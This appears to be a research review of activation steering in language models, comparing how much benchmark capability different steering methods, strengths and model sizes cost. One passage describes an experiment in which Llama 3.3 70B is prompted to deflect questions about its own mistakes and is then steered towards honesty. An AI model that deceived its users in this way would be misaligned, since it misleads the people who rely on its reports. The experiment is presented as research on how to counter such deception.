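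If the same relative strength does the same damage to models A and B, and this square law applies, a coefficient of 1 would raise model B's error by (0.27/0.12)² ≈ 5 times as much as model A's. Larger models would then appear more vulnerable to steering if B is the larger model, or less vulnerable if B is the smaller one, even though the two models are equally sturdy.

Raj provides some evidence that relative strength predicts damage in practice. Across his 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, the rise in prediction error on Wikipedia text had a rank correlation of 0.82 with relative strength. Model size cannot explain this correlation, because his models were all about the same size.

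This problem could affect the 8B and 70B comparison by Hao and colleagues, who used equal coefficients, and the declining fit by Ali and colleagues, which rests on a single steering strength. It cannot explain the results from directional ablation or rotation, which have no coefficient, or the narrowing window in the Gemma 3 experiment. The choice of layer or task could still have distorted those results.

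### Differences between families

If results vary more between model families than between sizes, comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another is weak evidence about the effect of size. Comparing different releases within a family has the same problem to a lesser extent.

Up to 14B, the results from Wu and colleagues suggest that differences between models matter more than size. Among their four models of 8B or 9B, the effect ranges from 7.0 for Mistral to 21.0 for Gemma, a threefold difference. Llama's effect stays between 11.0 and 13.1 from 1B to 8B. Qwen3's varies by a factor of 2.5 but doesn't rise or fall steadily with size, so differences between training runs seem a better explanation. Above 14B, the results are less clear. Llama's effect at 70B is about a third of its effect at 3B, a gap as large as the one between families, but the change in the search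 could account for some of it. The families also differ in several ways at once, including that the Llama models had been through instruction training and the Qwen models had not.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared how models arrange directions for different emotions. The arrangements in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92, the highest of any pair of instruction-tuned models in the study. The best layer for the emotion vectors was also at a similar relative depth in both Llama models, but ranged from 25% to 58% across all families. A layer chosen in one family may therefore suit a larger model from the same family better than a model of equal size from another. The Llama comparison covers only one pair of models, and neither is large.

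The broadest comparison comes from Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*. They tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, from 1.5B to about 70B parameters:

- **DoLa** compares the model's next-token predictions at the last layer with those at an earlier one, and favours tokens whose probability has risen. It is meant to make answers more factual, and it changes the final probabilities instead of the residual stream.
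- **Function vectors** combine the average outputs of attention heads that matter for a task, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding the vector to the stream should make the model do the task without seeing examples.
- **Task vectors** have the same aim, but replace the stream at one layer with a recording from a prompt that did include examples.

The team ran DoLa on ten models. On a version of TruthfulQA with one correct option per question, it raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32%, but most other models gained nothing. Three families appear at two sizes:

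| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B: 29% to 29% | 70B: 37% to 34% |
| Llama 3 | 8B: 32% to 32% | 70B: 35% to 35% |
| Qwen 2 | 7B: 39% to 37% | 72B: 44% to 39% |

The effect of DoLa also varied more between model families than between sizes. Within a family, it differed by at most 3 points from one size to another. Among models of about 7B parameters, it ranged from a gain of 6 points in the original Llama to a loss of 2 in Qwen 2.

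For the other two methods, Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, including translating words and naming capital cities. They compared each steered model, given no examples, with the same model given five examples. With default settings, function vectors recovered at least 90% of the five-example accuracy in 20% of model-task combinations. Trying different layers, strengths and numbers of attention heads raised this to 52%. A researcher who tested only the defaults would have missed that many models respond well to other settings. Task vectors reached the same level in 35% of combinations after a search over layers.

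Even after tuning, some models responded poorly at every layer, and the best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Da Silva and colleagues found no consistent pattern linking these differences to the number of layers, the width, the type of attention or other features of the architecture. They could not separate the effects of architecture from those of training data and methods.

They found one sign of a size trend. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13B parameters or more, but less consistently in smaller models. The usual measurement errors do not readily explain this difference. The team tried every layer in each model, so a poorly chosen layer cannot be the cause, and task vectors replace the residual stream instead of adding to it, so there was no coefficient to mismatch. However, seven models is a small sample, and the experiment measured whether steering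 produced a skill, not whether it damaged others.

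## How strength and method change the cost at a given size

Steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty lowered its MMLU score by 3 points with one method and 16 with another. That gap is wider than most that researchers have reported between small and large models. Strength also matters, because a model can lose almost no capability under weak edits and then fail abruptly as the edits get stronger.

### How the damage grows with strength

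A dose-response curve plots a model's scores against steering strength. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, plotted these curves for Gemma 2 2B, steered at layer 12. They compared four kinds of vector: a difference of means, the direction of a single SAE feature, and two kinds computed to strengthen chosen SAE features while disturbing others as little as possible. They rescaled every vector to length 1, so a scale of 50 meant adding a vector of length 50 for every method.

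Below a scale of about 50, all four methods left MMLU and MMLU-Pro scores close to the unsteered ones. Between 50 and 150 the scores fell sharply, and above 150 they approached zero. The model's error in predicting ordinary web text began to rise at a scale of about 40.

A score near zero is below chance on either test, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers. The lowest scores on the curve are therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge the model still had.

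The flat part has at least two explanations. Under the square law that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found for small edits, raising the strength from 40 to 80 adds 16 times as much error as raising it from 10 to 20. The disturbance can also grow without affecting accuracy scores until it starts to change the model's answers.

The position of the bend is approximate. Soo and colleagues used five questions from each MMLU subject, ten from each MMLU-Pro category and three steering targets (anger, Christian evangelism and conspiracy theories). They drew the curves for the 2B model only, so the bend could be elsewhere in a larger model.

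Three of the four methods slightly raised MMLU-Pro scores at low strength. Soo and colleagues suggest that a weak vector may act as helpful noise. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports a similar gain on MMLU from weak steering in the same model, but the gain disappeared or became a loss when the researchers reversed the vector. Noise should help about equally in either direction, so the gain seems to depend on what the vector represents.

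In another experiment, researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer by adding the direction of an SAE feature at layer 15. The best strength was about half the length of a typical activation at that layer. Fluency and instruction-following were already dropping at that strength. At higher strengths, the mentions became rarer again because the model wrote little except repeated letters.

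Even the best strength was a poor compromise. Over 400 prompts, a judge's ratings of the steered model averaged 1.03 out of 2 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. An unsteered model instructed to mention the tower in its system prompt scored 1.55 for fluency.

The right strength also depended on the prompt. With a coefficient of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, while a coefficient of 11 produced repetitive nonsense. When the user asked for business ideas, a coefficient of 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 made the model clearly mention the tower. No single coefficient suits every prompt, and an average over many prompts can hide this.

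The Paris vector from Wu and colleagues reduced Llama 3.1 8B to repetition at a strength below half the activation length, so half is not a general rule. The two experiments steered at different layers, but they suggest that one model can tolerate very different strengths along different directions. A safe range, such as the one Anthropic reported for Claude 3 Sonnet, may therefore apply only to the features tested.

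### Three rules for steering a 70B model

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared three steering methods on Llama 3.3 70B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave the model a system prompt describing a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, with instructions to deflect questions about the mistake. They then steered the model to admit the mistake.

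To find the direction, they trained a classifier to separate the model's activations during honest answers from those during dishonest ones. The classifier supplied a unit vector v, nearly parallel to the difference of means, and a boundary m. If a token's component along v, ρ = h · v, is below m, the token counts as dishonest. The three methods use this information differently:

- Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient (SwFC) ignores the boundary and adds the same vector to every token, as ordinary activation addition does.
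- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) edits only tokens below the boundary, and moves all of them to the same target s: h' = h + (s − ρ)v.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) also edits only tokens below the boundary, but moves each one in proportion to its distance from it: h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v. With α = 1, the token ends up as far above the boundary as it was below.

Suppose the boundary is 2, the target is 5 and SwFC adds 4. The table shows where three tokens end up, with α = 1 for StMP.

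| Component before steering | SwFC | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (far below the boundary) | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 (just below) | 5.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 (above) | 7 | 3 | 3 |

StTP and StMP treat the first and last tokens identically, but StTP moves the middle token by 3.5 and StMP moves it by 1.

Herbster and colleagues repeated the experiment with a system prompt that made the model dismissive towards distressed users, this time steering towards compassion. A judge rated the unsteered model 24 out of 100 for honesty and 25 for compassion under the hostile prompts. The model's normal MMLU score was 82.2.

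| Method | Honesty rating | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion rating | MMLU, compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwFC | 75 | About 69 | 78 | About 75 |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

Honesty steering lowered MMLU scores by 3.3 points with StMP and 16.4 points with StTP. Herbster and colleagues attribute the larger drop to neutral tokens, such as those in exam questions, which needed no correction. The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest accounts of the model's own failures, so its training did not determine which side of the boundary exam questions should fall on. In Llama, neutral tokens fell below the boundary or close to it, so StTP edited many of them as if they were dishonest.

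It also moved tokens a long way, to a target that was 36 standard deviations above the average for honest answers at the chosen setting. A token barely below the boundary was moved almost as far as a plainly dishonest one, whereas StMP would have made only a small edit to it.

Results from a second model support this explanation. In Qwen3.6 27B, StTP with honesty steering lowered the MMLU score by only about 0.6 points, so the method does not always cause a large loss. But the two models differ in many ways besides the position of the boundary. Moving the boundary in Llama and rerunning MMLU would be a more direct test.

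StMP's advantage may come partly from weaker steering. It raised the honesty rating by 38 points, compared with 53 for StTP. But StMP also lost less for each point of honesty gained, about 0.09 MMLU points, compared with 0.31 for StTP and 0.25 for SwFC. It did fairly well on MASK, a separate honesty test, raising the score from 53.6% to 75.5%, while StTP reached 81.2%. The team used the highest StMP coefficient they had tried, so a stronger setting might close the honesty gap but cause a larger MMLU loss.

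How the team chose settings also affected the result. They picked the settings with the highest honesty or compassion rating that kept coherence at 90% or more of its normal level, without using MMLU scores. StTP met the coherence requirement with a rating of 87, against 95 for the honest, unsteered model. A fixed limit on benchmark losses would have ruled that setting out.

The flat part of the dose-response curve can be missing, as it was with SwFC for a third behaviour, toxicity. Herbster and colleagues steered the same 70B model and asked a judge to choose between its steered and unsteered answers, so a 50% win rate would mean no loss. With SwFC, the steered model won 37% of the time at a coefficient of 1, 6% at 3 and 1% at 4. With StTP it won between 44% and 51% of the time at every strength they tried, and with StMP between 49% and 53%. The fixed vector used in SwFC therefore did serious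 damage at a strength where the other two methods did little.

### Method against size

The table compares the difference in MMLU points lost between StMP and StTP with the differences that other researchers found between model sizes.

| Comparison | What differs | Gap in points lost |
|---|---|---|
| StTP and StMP, honesty, Llama 3.3 70B | Method | 13.1 |
| SwFC and StMP, compassion, Llama 3.3 70B | Method | About 7 |
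| StTP for honesty and for compassion, Llama 3.3 70B | Behaviour | 12.5 |
| Auto Steer at 8B and 70B (Sprejer and colleagues) | Size | 5.7 |
| Coefficient of +2 at 8B and 70B (Hao and colleagues) | Size | About 9 |
| Largest loss at 3B and 14B, Qwen2.5 (Li and colleagues) | Size | 3.1 |

The figure for Hao and colleagues again assumes unsteered scores of 65% and 80%. The comparison also somewhat favours method over size, because the first row compares the best of three methods with the worst, while each size comparison uses only one method. None of the experiments matched the amount of behaviour change exactly. Still, changing the method within one model can evidently alter the loss as much as a roughly ninefold change in size does.

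Llama 3.3 70B lost 12.1 points on average under Auto Steer, but only 0.1 when StMP steered it towards compassion. Both experiments used nominally the same model, so the difference must come from the method, the behaviour, the steering strength or the test format.

The steering method can also determine whether two models appear to differ. When steered for honesty with StTP, Llama 3.3 70B lost about 27 times as many MMLU points as Qwen3.6 27B, but with StMP both stayed within about 3 points of their unsteered scores. A researcher who tested only StTP could easily have blamed Llama's larger drop on its size or model family, when the cause was a badly placed boundary.

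Soo and colleagues found something similar when they measured how well steering worked. They multiplied a behaviour rating by a coherence rating, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the product over nine steering goals.

| Vector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE feature | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Difference of means | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Calculated for one chosen feature | 0.37 | 0.35 |
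| Calculated for several features | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The two simpler vectors worked better in the 9B model than in the 2B model, and the two calculated ones worked worse. No vector's score changed by more than 0.09 between sizes, while the best and worst vectors differed by 0.33 at 2B and 0.17 at 9B. One weakness of the size comparison is that the team steered at layer 12 in both models, which is 46% of the way through the 2B model's 26 layers but 29% of the way through the 9B model's 42.

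### Which tokens to edit

Steering also requires choosing which tokens to steer. The model processes each token using information from earlier ones through attention, so steering the prompt tokens changes the information available throughout the answer. Steering that starts at the first generated token leaves the model's processing of the prompt unchanged.

Herbster and colleagues compared steering every token with steering only the generated tokens in Llama 3.3 70B. Honesty rose from 24 to between 62 and 77, depending on the method, when they steered every token. It reached only 38 to 42 when they steered just the generated tokens, though coherence was up to 2 points higher. They found the same pattern in Qwen3.6 27B, and suggest that steering the prompt weakens the hostile instruction before the answer begins.

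Their MMLU results all come from steering every token. Steering only the answer would probably do less damage, but a benchmark could easily exaggerate this advantage. A model predicts the first token of its answer from the last token of the prompt. If a test scores only that first token, such as the letter A, B, C or D, steering that begins after the prompt cannot change the score, even if it makes longer answers incoherent.

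In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) wanted models to answer from a supplied document when it contradicted what the models had memorized. They edited activations only at the last token of the prompt. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so this edit leaves the representations of the document and the rest of the question unchanged, and the model can still use them while it writes.

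Zhang and colleagues also edited fewer SAE features. Earlier methods could need more than 50 in a single layer, chosen because they were more active when the model followed the document. In two layers of Gemma 2 9B, the team found that some individual features worked better alone than the whole set did. They chose eight features for this model by tracing which features activated others, and the eight together worked better than any one of them.

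The edits had to be strong because they changed so few features, and the team set each edit's strength as a multiple of the feature's largest recorded activation. Across three models of 8B or 9B parameters and two datasets, accuracy was on average 18% higher than with the best many-feature method. The team also tested questions where the document and the model's memory agreed, and reported relatively small side effects. That check resembles the original task, so it is weak evidence about mathematics or general knowledge. The experiment suggests that measures of an intervention's strength should include the number of edited features and tokens as well as the coefficient.

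Steering at every token can also do damage that builds up over a conversation, which a benchmark of single questions would not detect. In ten-turn exchanges with distressed users, Herbster and colleagues measured the share of four-word sequences that Llama repeated within a reply. With SwFC, this share rose from about 4% to 18% by turn 9, while with StMP it stayed stable. The repetition may have grown because each reply becomes part of the context for the next.

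### Twenty-three methods at two sizes

The widest comparison of methods comes from SteerScope, the test suite introduced in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* The researchers steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B to bring up concepts in their answers, and a judge rated how clearly each concept appeared on a scale from 0 to 2. They combined eleven measures of side effects:

- MMLU, TruthfulQA, MATH and SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks
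- fluency, relevance to the question, and obedience to formatting and other checkable instructions
- two measures of social bias
- how often the model complied with harmful requests, and how often it refused harmless ones

For each measure, they divided the deterioration by the measure's full range, then averaged the eleven results:

composite cost = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁)/11

A composite cost of 0.10 means that the measures worsened by an average of 10% of their ranges.

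A-PSR, one of the most effective methods, learns a direction for each layer and adjusts the strength of the edit at every token. It raised the concept rating by 1.20 points in the 2B model, at a composite cost of 0.11, and by 1.30 points in the 9B model, at a composite cost of 0.12.

This is only weak evidence that capability loss stays the same. If a model's MMLU score falls by 10 percentage points and nothing else changes, the composite rises by 0.10/11, or about 0.009. That is close to the difference between 0.11 and 0.12, so similar composites could reflect quite different losses of knowledge. The MATH questions also came only from the benchmark's easiest level, which makes the composite less sensitive to losses in advanced reasoning.

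The choice of layer complicates comparisons between the two models for many of the other methods. The single-layer methods edited layer 20 in both models, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model, with six layers after it, but 48% of the way through the 9B model, with 22 layers after it. A-PSR avoids this problem because it edits every layer.

The table compares methods on individual measures, using the English results from a separate test on 50 concepts. It includes prompting, the ordinary difference-of-means vector, and the seven learned steering methods that raised the concept rating by at least 0.6 in both models. The concept and relevance ratings both run from 0 to 2, and relevance measures whether an answer still addresses the question.

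| Method | Concept gained, 2B | Relevance lost, 2B | Concept gained, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| A-PSR (all layers) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| S-PSR (one layer) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.33 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.24 | 0.91 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
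| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 1.39 | 0.66 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.41 |

In the 9B model, the seven learned methods produced fairly similar concept gains, from 1.15 to 1.41, but their relevance losses ranged from 0.20 to 0.91. Moving from 2B to 9B reduced the loss for four methods and increased it for three. The largest increase, for ReFT-r1, came with a much larger concept gain, so at least part of that increase probably reflects stronger steering. For the other six methods, the loss changed by at most 0.29 between the two sizes, less than half the spread among methods at 9B.

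A-PSR and S-PSR are versions of the same method, but A-PSR acts on every layer and S-PSR on only one. In both models, A-PSR added more of the concept and reduced relevance less than S-PSR did. The difference in concept gain was much larger at 2B, where S-PSR acted late in the model, than at 9B, where it acted near the middle. S-PSR's improvement with size could therefore be due to the change in relative depth.

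Several steering methods made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but always at a higher composite cost. To check whether this depended on weighting the eleven measures equally, the researchers tried a million random sets of weights. Prompting remained unbeaten in 99.8% of them at 2B and 99.9% at 9B. When they favoured weights concentrated on a few measures, the figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. These percentages do not account for measurement error.

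This task may have been easier to do by prompting than removing a behaviour would be. An instruction to mention a concept is simple, and nothing else in the prompt conflicted with it. In the honesty experiment, the system prompt instructed the model to deceive, so an added instruction to be honest would have conflicted with it.

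## Which benchmarks register the damage

Most of the losses compared so far were measured on MMLU, and unchanged MMLU scores are the main evidence that steering does little damage. But settings chosen to limit losses on MMLU and two similar benchmarks have still lowered scores on arithmetic word problems by about 10 points. The measured loss also depends on the model's unsteered score. The same damage can look small in a 1B model that mostly guesses, large in an 8B model, and small again in a model that gets nearly everything right.

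### Testing the chosen settings again

Raj asked whether a coefficient that looks safe when a developer chooses it still looks safe on new questions. For each of his 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, he picked the coefficient that changed the behaviour most while meeting his limit of 1, 3 or 5 points on each of MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. He then tested that coefficient on new questions.

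His limit applies to the lower end of a confidence interval, so a setting can fail even when its measured loss is within the limit. Suppose steering turns 60 of 1,500 MMLU answers from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right. The net loss is 15 answers, or 1 point. The uncertainty comes from the 105 answers that switched:

standard error ≈ √105/1,500 ≈ 0.7 points

lower end ≈ −1.0 − 1.96 × 0.7 ≈ −2.3 points

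This setting passes the 3-point limit and fails the 1-point limit. Raj found the interval by resampling the questions 10,000 times, which gives nearly the same answer.

An edit can also fail without doing any net harm. On 1,500 questions, an edit that breaks as many answers as it fixes passes the 1-point limit only if it breaks or fixes at most 58 in total, or about 4%. The 3-point limit allows 527.

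Raj counted a setting as surviving if it still changed the behaviour and met the capability limit on fresh data. With a 1-point limit, 9 of the 24 nonzero settings survived (37.5%). With a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 survived (72.7%), and with a 5-point limit, 43 of 56 did (76.8%).

The low survival rate at 1 point (37.5%) is weak evidence of damage, because harmless edits could also produce it. Of those 24 settings, 23 still changed the behaviour, so nearly all the failures came from the capability limit. But a harmless edit that switched about 50 answers per benchmark, with gains and losses equally likely, would pass on 1,500 fresh MMLU questions only a little over half the time, and on all three benchmarks less than one time in five.

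With a 3-point limit, the same harmless edit would almost always pass, but 11 of the 55 settings failed the capability test. Those failures probably reflect real losses, though not necessarily large ones. Raj's procedure favours the setting with the strongest effect among those that pass, so many of the chosen settings were probably close to the limit, where a slightly lower score by chance on the second set of questions is enough to fail.

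The benchmark closest to its limit was often MMLU in Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag in the other three models. A developer who checked only MMLU would often have missed the benchmark that should have determined the steering strength.

### Arithmetic and ordinary text

Raj then ran the 3-point settings on two tests that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K, the arithmetic word problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.6%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a rise of this size means the model typically gave the correct next token about 6% less probability.

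The GSM8K average is more reliable than the result for any single setting. Raj used 64 questions, so each is worth 1.6 points, and only 14 of the 56 individual results had an interval that excluded zero. All 56 used the same questions, so averaging removes less noise than it would with separate tests. Still, a mean loss of 10 points is more than three times the limit the settings had met on the other benchmarks. A change of format probably doesn't explain the loss, because Raj's scoring rule checked for the right number rather than one exact layout.

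His breakdown by model shows how closely the damage followed relative strength. The table gives rank correlations over the 14 settings in each model.

| Model | Strength and GSM8K loss | Strength and rise in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 | 0.71 |

Stronger edits did more damage on both tests in all four models. The correlation is weaker for GSM8K, at least partly because 64 questions give a noisy score, while the Wikipedia test uses 32,768 tokens per model. In Llama 3.1, the ordinary correlation between edit strength and GSM8K loss was 0.82. This measure gives extreme values more weight than a rank correlation does, so a few strong edits may account for much of that model's loss.

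### Picking a letter and writing out an answer

GSM8K differs from the other three benchmarks in both subject and format, and the format could explain much of the gap. A typical multiple-choice test only requires the model to rank a few options, whereas a word problem requires it to write out its working, with the steering edit applied at every token and each step building on the ones before.

Suppose a model gets each step right 97% of the time, and steering lowers this to 95%. If one mistake ruins the answer, the scores are:

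| Steps | Unsteered | Steered | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 95% | 2 |
| 5 | 86% | 77% | 8 |
| 20 | 54% | 36% | 19 |

Small damage per step can therefore become a large loss over a long answer. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one, but models sometimes do, as when Llama 3.3 70B restarted off-topic answers. Reasoning models write long working before they answer, which gives mistakes more chances to build up but may also let the models correct more of them. This argument alone therefore cannot show whether reasoning models lose more performance.

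Some damage appears only when a model has to write at length. Raj gave each model 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, again with the 3-point settings. Llama 3.1 had not ended 7 of its 24 replies after 4,096 tokens when he subtracted the refusal vector, and 5 of 24 when he added the hallucination vector. The other three models had no such failures. Both settings had passed all three multiple-choice benchmarks when Raj chose them, but those benchmarks ask for only one letter, so they cannot detect that a model fails to end its replies.

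The intended effect can also disappear in written answers. A judge rated hallucination at 1.86 out of 4 for the unsteered models, and at about 2.08 whether Raj added the vector or subtracted it. A rise in both directions looks more like general damage than control over hallucination, although the change is small. Steering worked as intended on sycophancy, with ratings of 1.35 when he subtracted the vector, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when he added it.

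Testing whether a model's writing is coherent can also miss damage. When Hao and colleagues steered an 8B and a 70B model, the 70B model stayed coherent over a wide range of coefficients but lost more on MMLU than the 8B model did.

The language of the prompt also matters. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* tested Gemma 2 2B on instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. It compared steered and unsteered scores within each language, on a scale from 0 to 2.

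| Difference-of-means vector | English | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Concept gained | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Relevance lost | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Fluency lost | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Steering added the concept equally well in English and in the other languages, but it reduced relevance and fluency more than twice as much outside English. Of 13 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages and 9 reduced fluency more. An English benchmark would have underestimated the damage for most of them.

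The same researchers found that the ranking of methods depends on the measure, and that the measures agreed more closely in the 9B model than in the 2B model. A comparison between model sizes based on one benchmark could therefore change with a different benchmark, especially for smaller models.

### Knowledge and reasoning

If damage builds up over steps, reasoning tests should suffer more than knowledge tests. An early experiment on Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8B model from Microsoft, only partly supports this. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make the model refuse harmful requests more often. They found an SAE feature that was active when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and held it at a high value after the sixth layer. They also added back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reproduce,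 so poor reconstruction does not explain the losses below.

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Feature held at 10 | Feature held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Whether knowledge (MMLU) or reasoning (GSM8K) suffered more depends on how the loss is measured. In percentage points, GSM8K fell further at both settings, by 12.5 against 10.2 at the first and 46.9 against 32.8 at the second. But guessing alone would earn about 25 points on MMLU. As a share of the score above guessing, MMLU lost more, 23% against 15% at the first setting and 75% against 57% at the second. These results therefore don't show that multi-step answers are more fragile.

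Some of the drop in MMLU scores may not reflect lost knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that the steered model chose option C far more often than any other. A model that always answers C is right about a quarter of the time, even if it could have explained the correct answers. The team found no case in which the model refused a benchmark question, so excessive refusal did not cause the drop. Scores fell in every broad category of MMLU, including mathematics.

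The team then tried a feature with no obvious connection to safety, one that made the model bring up Western philosophy. Accuracy fell again, in some cases by more than with the refusal feature, and in one answer the model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage is therefore not specific to refusal, but it could still be specific to the sixth layer or to that SAE, because both features came from that layer and SAE.

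Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.9 points on MMLU and 4.1 on TruthfulQA when steering amplified refusal. Its reported GSM8K score fell from 78.9% to 60.65%, but 60.65% is also the reported share of safe prompts that the steered model refused on another test. One of the two figures may be a copying error, so the GSM8K loss needs checking.

Other edits harm knowledge more than reasoning. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, steered six models of 7B to 14B to judge arguments by their form. Models tend to reject a valid argument if its conclusion is absurd, such as that dolphins live in the desert, and to accept an invalid one if its conclusion is true. The team trained a small network to predict the activation a model would have if letters replaced the nouns, as in "All A are B". They then blended this prediction,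 â, into the middle layers:

h' = (1 − α)h + αâ

The blend grew stronger towards the end of the argument. In English, it raised the score from an average of 58.1 to 97.0 on a measure that rewards accuracy and penalizes reliance on plausibility.

On a multilingual version of MMLU, the steered models lost more accuracy in factual subjects, such as geography, biology and world history, than in abstract algebra and formal logic. Maraia and colleagues expected this because they had designed the edit to suppress content and keep structure. Another possible explanation is that the models started closer to chance in abstract algebra, usually one of the harder MMLU subjects, and so had less accuracy to lose there. Both groups of questions are multiple-choice, so the result doesn't show how steering affects long written reasoning.

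At the steering strengths the team selected, with α between about 0.4 and 0.6, perplexity on ordinary web text rose by no more than about 5%. It rose by more than 10% only at 0.8 and above. Steering can therefore damage a model's factual recall even when it barely changes how well the model predicts text.

An overall MMLU score can hide selective loss. If the 57 subjects count equally and three of them fall by 20 points each, the average falls by about 1 point. The edit would pass most limits on capability loss, yet it could make the model useless to someone who needed it for those three subjects.

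### Starting near chance or near a perfect score

A benchmark can show little damage when the unsteered model already scores near chance, which is called a floor effect. In *Deep Noir*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) built a system that automatically searches for the best layer, attention heads and steering strength, and used it to improve models' spam detection and sentiment judgments. They checked for side effects on 200 MMLU questions. Their three 1B models scored between 22% and 29% without steering, and guessing would give 25%.

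Steering for spam detection changed the three scores by −9.5, +8.5 and −2.5 points. Lost knowledge cannot explain most of the 9.5-point fall, because a model that starts at 29% or less is at most 4 points above the 25% expected by chance. It is more likely that steering changed which answer letter the model prefers. A model that nearly always answers C will score close to the percentage of the 200 questions whose answer is C, which may not be 25%. Bobe and colleagues call these changes noisy.

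They also compare a 9.5-point fall in the 1B Llama model with a 10-point fall in Mistral 7B. The similarity is poor evidence that size makes no difference. On their multiple-choice reasoning tests, models from 1B to 9B scored only 22% to 31%, so the 7B model may also have started close to chance. Gemma 7B also started close to chance in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

At the other end of the scale, a strong model can get somewhat worse and still answer most questions correctly, which is called a ceiling effect.

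A simple calculation shows how both effects distort a comparison between sizes. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of four-option questions and guesses on the rest:

score = s + 0.25(1 − s)

Let steering halve the odds that the model knows an answer, s/(1 − s). A model that scores 85% knows 80% of the answers, which is odds of 4 to 1. Halving the odds gives 2 to 1, so the model now knows two thirds of the answers and scores 75%. The same damage at other starting points gives:

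| Score before steering | Score after steering | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 26.0% | 1.0 |
| 45% | 36.5% | 8.5 |
| 65% | 52.3% | 12.7 |
| 85% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| 95% | 90.6% | 4.4 |

Someone who tested models with these starting scores would conclude that steering harms the middle model most and barely affects the smallest and largest, even though the example assumes the same damage to all three. The distortion is mild between 65% and 85%, roughly where the 8B and 70B models in this literature start, but severe when one of the models is near either end of the scale.

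Setting the maximum acceptable drop in percentage points makes the floor effect worse. A model that scores 27% on a four-choice benchmark could lose all the ability the benchmark measures and fall only 2 points, to the 25% expected from guessing. With enough questions to make the score precise, it would stay within a 3-point limit at any steering strength, and its range of usable strengths would look wider than that of a more capable model.

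It helps to give strong models harder tests and weak models easier ones, but researchers then have to compare drops in score on different questions. Prediction error avoids the floor and ceiling of a multiple-choice score. Because models divide text into tokens differently, researchers have to compare each steered model's error with that of the same model unsteered, as Raj did. Prediction error can also miss a loss of factual recall.

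Ceilings also affect how well steering appears to work. The table shows the classification accuracy that Bobe and colleagues measured in Llama models before and after steering.

| Model | Sentiment | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 77.6% to 89.2% (+11.6) | 57.7% to 78.6% (+20.9) |
| 3B | 82.4% to 92.4% (+10.0) | 55.6% to 83.2% (+27.6) |
| 8B | 92.0% to 94.0% (+2.0) | 53.6% to 82.8% (+29.2) |

Steering's benefit nearly disappears at 8B on sentiment classification but grows with each increase in model size on spam classification. The unsteered 8B model already classified 92% of the sentiment examples correctly, so steering could add at most 8 points, while all three models started near 50% on spam. The spam trend is uncertain because the 1B figure averages 13 runs over five datasets, while the larger models had five runs each. The 8B model also ran with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Bobe and colleagues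 report a 25.6-point gain on spam for the 3B model, but their scores with and without steering differ by 27.6 points.

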